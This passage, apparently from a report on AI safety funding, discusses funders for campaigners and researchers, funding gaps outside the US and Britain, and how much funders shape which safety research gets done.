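Tallinn is the most natural patron for campaigners, since he wants legal limits on AI. But SFF's rules exclude some of them. The company that runs its grant process doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. A campaign that depended on Tallinn's money would have to be careful about its tone.

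The Future of Life Institute pays people to make videos and other online content about AI, and since September 2026 it has prioritized subjects such as loss of control and companies' race to replace human workers. This money would help with publicity but not with running a membership organization.

Campaigners can raise money from the public more easily than theorists can. Someone worried about losing their job to AI might give $20 to a campaign but is very unlikely to give it to a mathematician. It is also hard for opponents to attack a campaign funded by small donations as the work of a billionaire. But small donations would probably not pay for a large professional staff unless public concern about AI grew a lot.

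### Countries with few local donors

AI safety groups outside the United States and Britain often have no funder nearby. Astralis is the best candidate to replace Coefficient Giving in Europe and Asia. It gave more than $30 million to over 15 organizations in its first 18 months, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The GTR fund could help too, but it has only about $10 million to give this year.

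Neither fund focuses on Africa or Latin America. A group in Nairobi or São Paulo would probably have to persuade a funder who had never visited it, or find a local donor with little previous interest in AI.

International programs don't automatically solve this problem. The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries, but DSIT reports that the 60 winning projects came from only eight. The best proposals may well have come from those eight, which already have strong universities and experienced supervisors. But if every funder chooses only the best current proposals, other countries won't build the experience they need to compete.

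Some governments outside the traditional centers are taking an interest in AI safety research. In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting on research priorities that led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The organizers want companies and governments to invest more in safety research. A list of agreed priorities could help a researcher in Asia justify a grant application, but the researcher would still need a funder.

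### Do funders decide what researchers study?

All of this assumes that funding strongly influences what people study. Attempts to trace the history of AI safety suggest that evidence and talent may matter more. Interpretability grew very fast with little recorded grant money. Agent foundations lost ground when large language models gave researchers real systems to experiment on. Training models from human feedback began partly as safety research, and companies now do it routinely because it works.

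If this view is right, the classification matters less than it seems, because good researchers would move toward whatever seemed promising and funders would eventually follow. Open Philanthropy has admitted it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's history also supports this view. It was the leading center for agent foundations and still had donors when it turned to campaigning in 2024. Its leaders changed direction because they no longer believed the research would succeed in time, and more money would probably not have persuaded them to continue.

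But the history of interpretability is weaker evidence than it seems. AI companies did much of the research and paid for it through salaries and computing power, which don't appear in a list of grants. Interpretability's success fits the classification quite well because the field had a large funder outside philanthropy.

Funders also influence research by announcing what they will pay for. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for a list of research areas that its staff had drawn up with technical advisers. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* likewise set out the areas it had chosen to focus on and was excited to fund. A researcher who needs a salary will look at such a list before deciding what to propose. But both funders were also responding to what researchers had already found, so it is hard to say whether funders or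 researchers were setting the direction.

The 2024 cuts are better evidence that funding itself affects which research gets done. Good Ventures said its leaders had taken on too many subjects and wanted to focus on fewer that they believed in and had time for. It stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of the affected groups' work. Funding therefore fell for reasons that had little to do with new evidence about those subjects. Digital sentience researchers then struggled to get long-term funding commitments, even though their questions were as important as before.

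A shortage of talent limits what money can do. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find founders for basic problems in AI safety that "no one owns". It would not have to search for them if funding alone determined what people worked on. The shortage would get worse if Coefficient Giving withdrew its funding, because someone who might have started an organization could take a job at an AI company instead.

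The evidence suggests that funders have more influence over how many people work on a question than over whether anyone does. A few determined people kept agent foundations going without Open Philanthropy, but they did not build a field of 200 people. A promising result would probably attract researchers and money to almost any subject over ten years, but in the first two years after a withdrawal, most researchers would have to work on whatever someone was willing to pay for.
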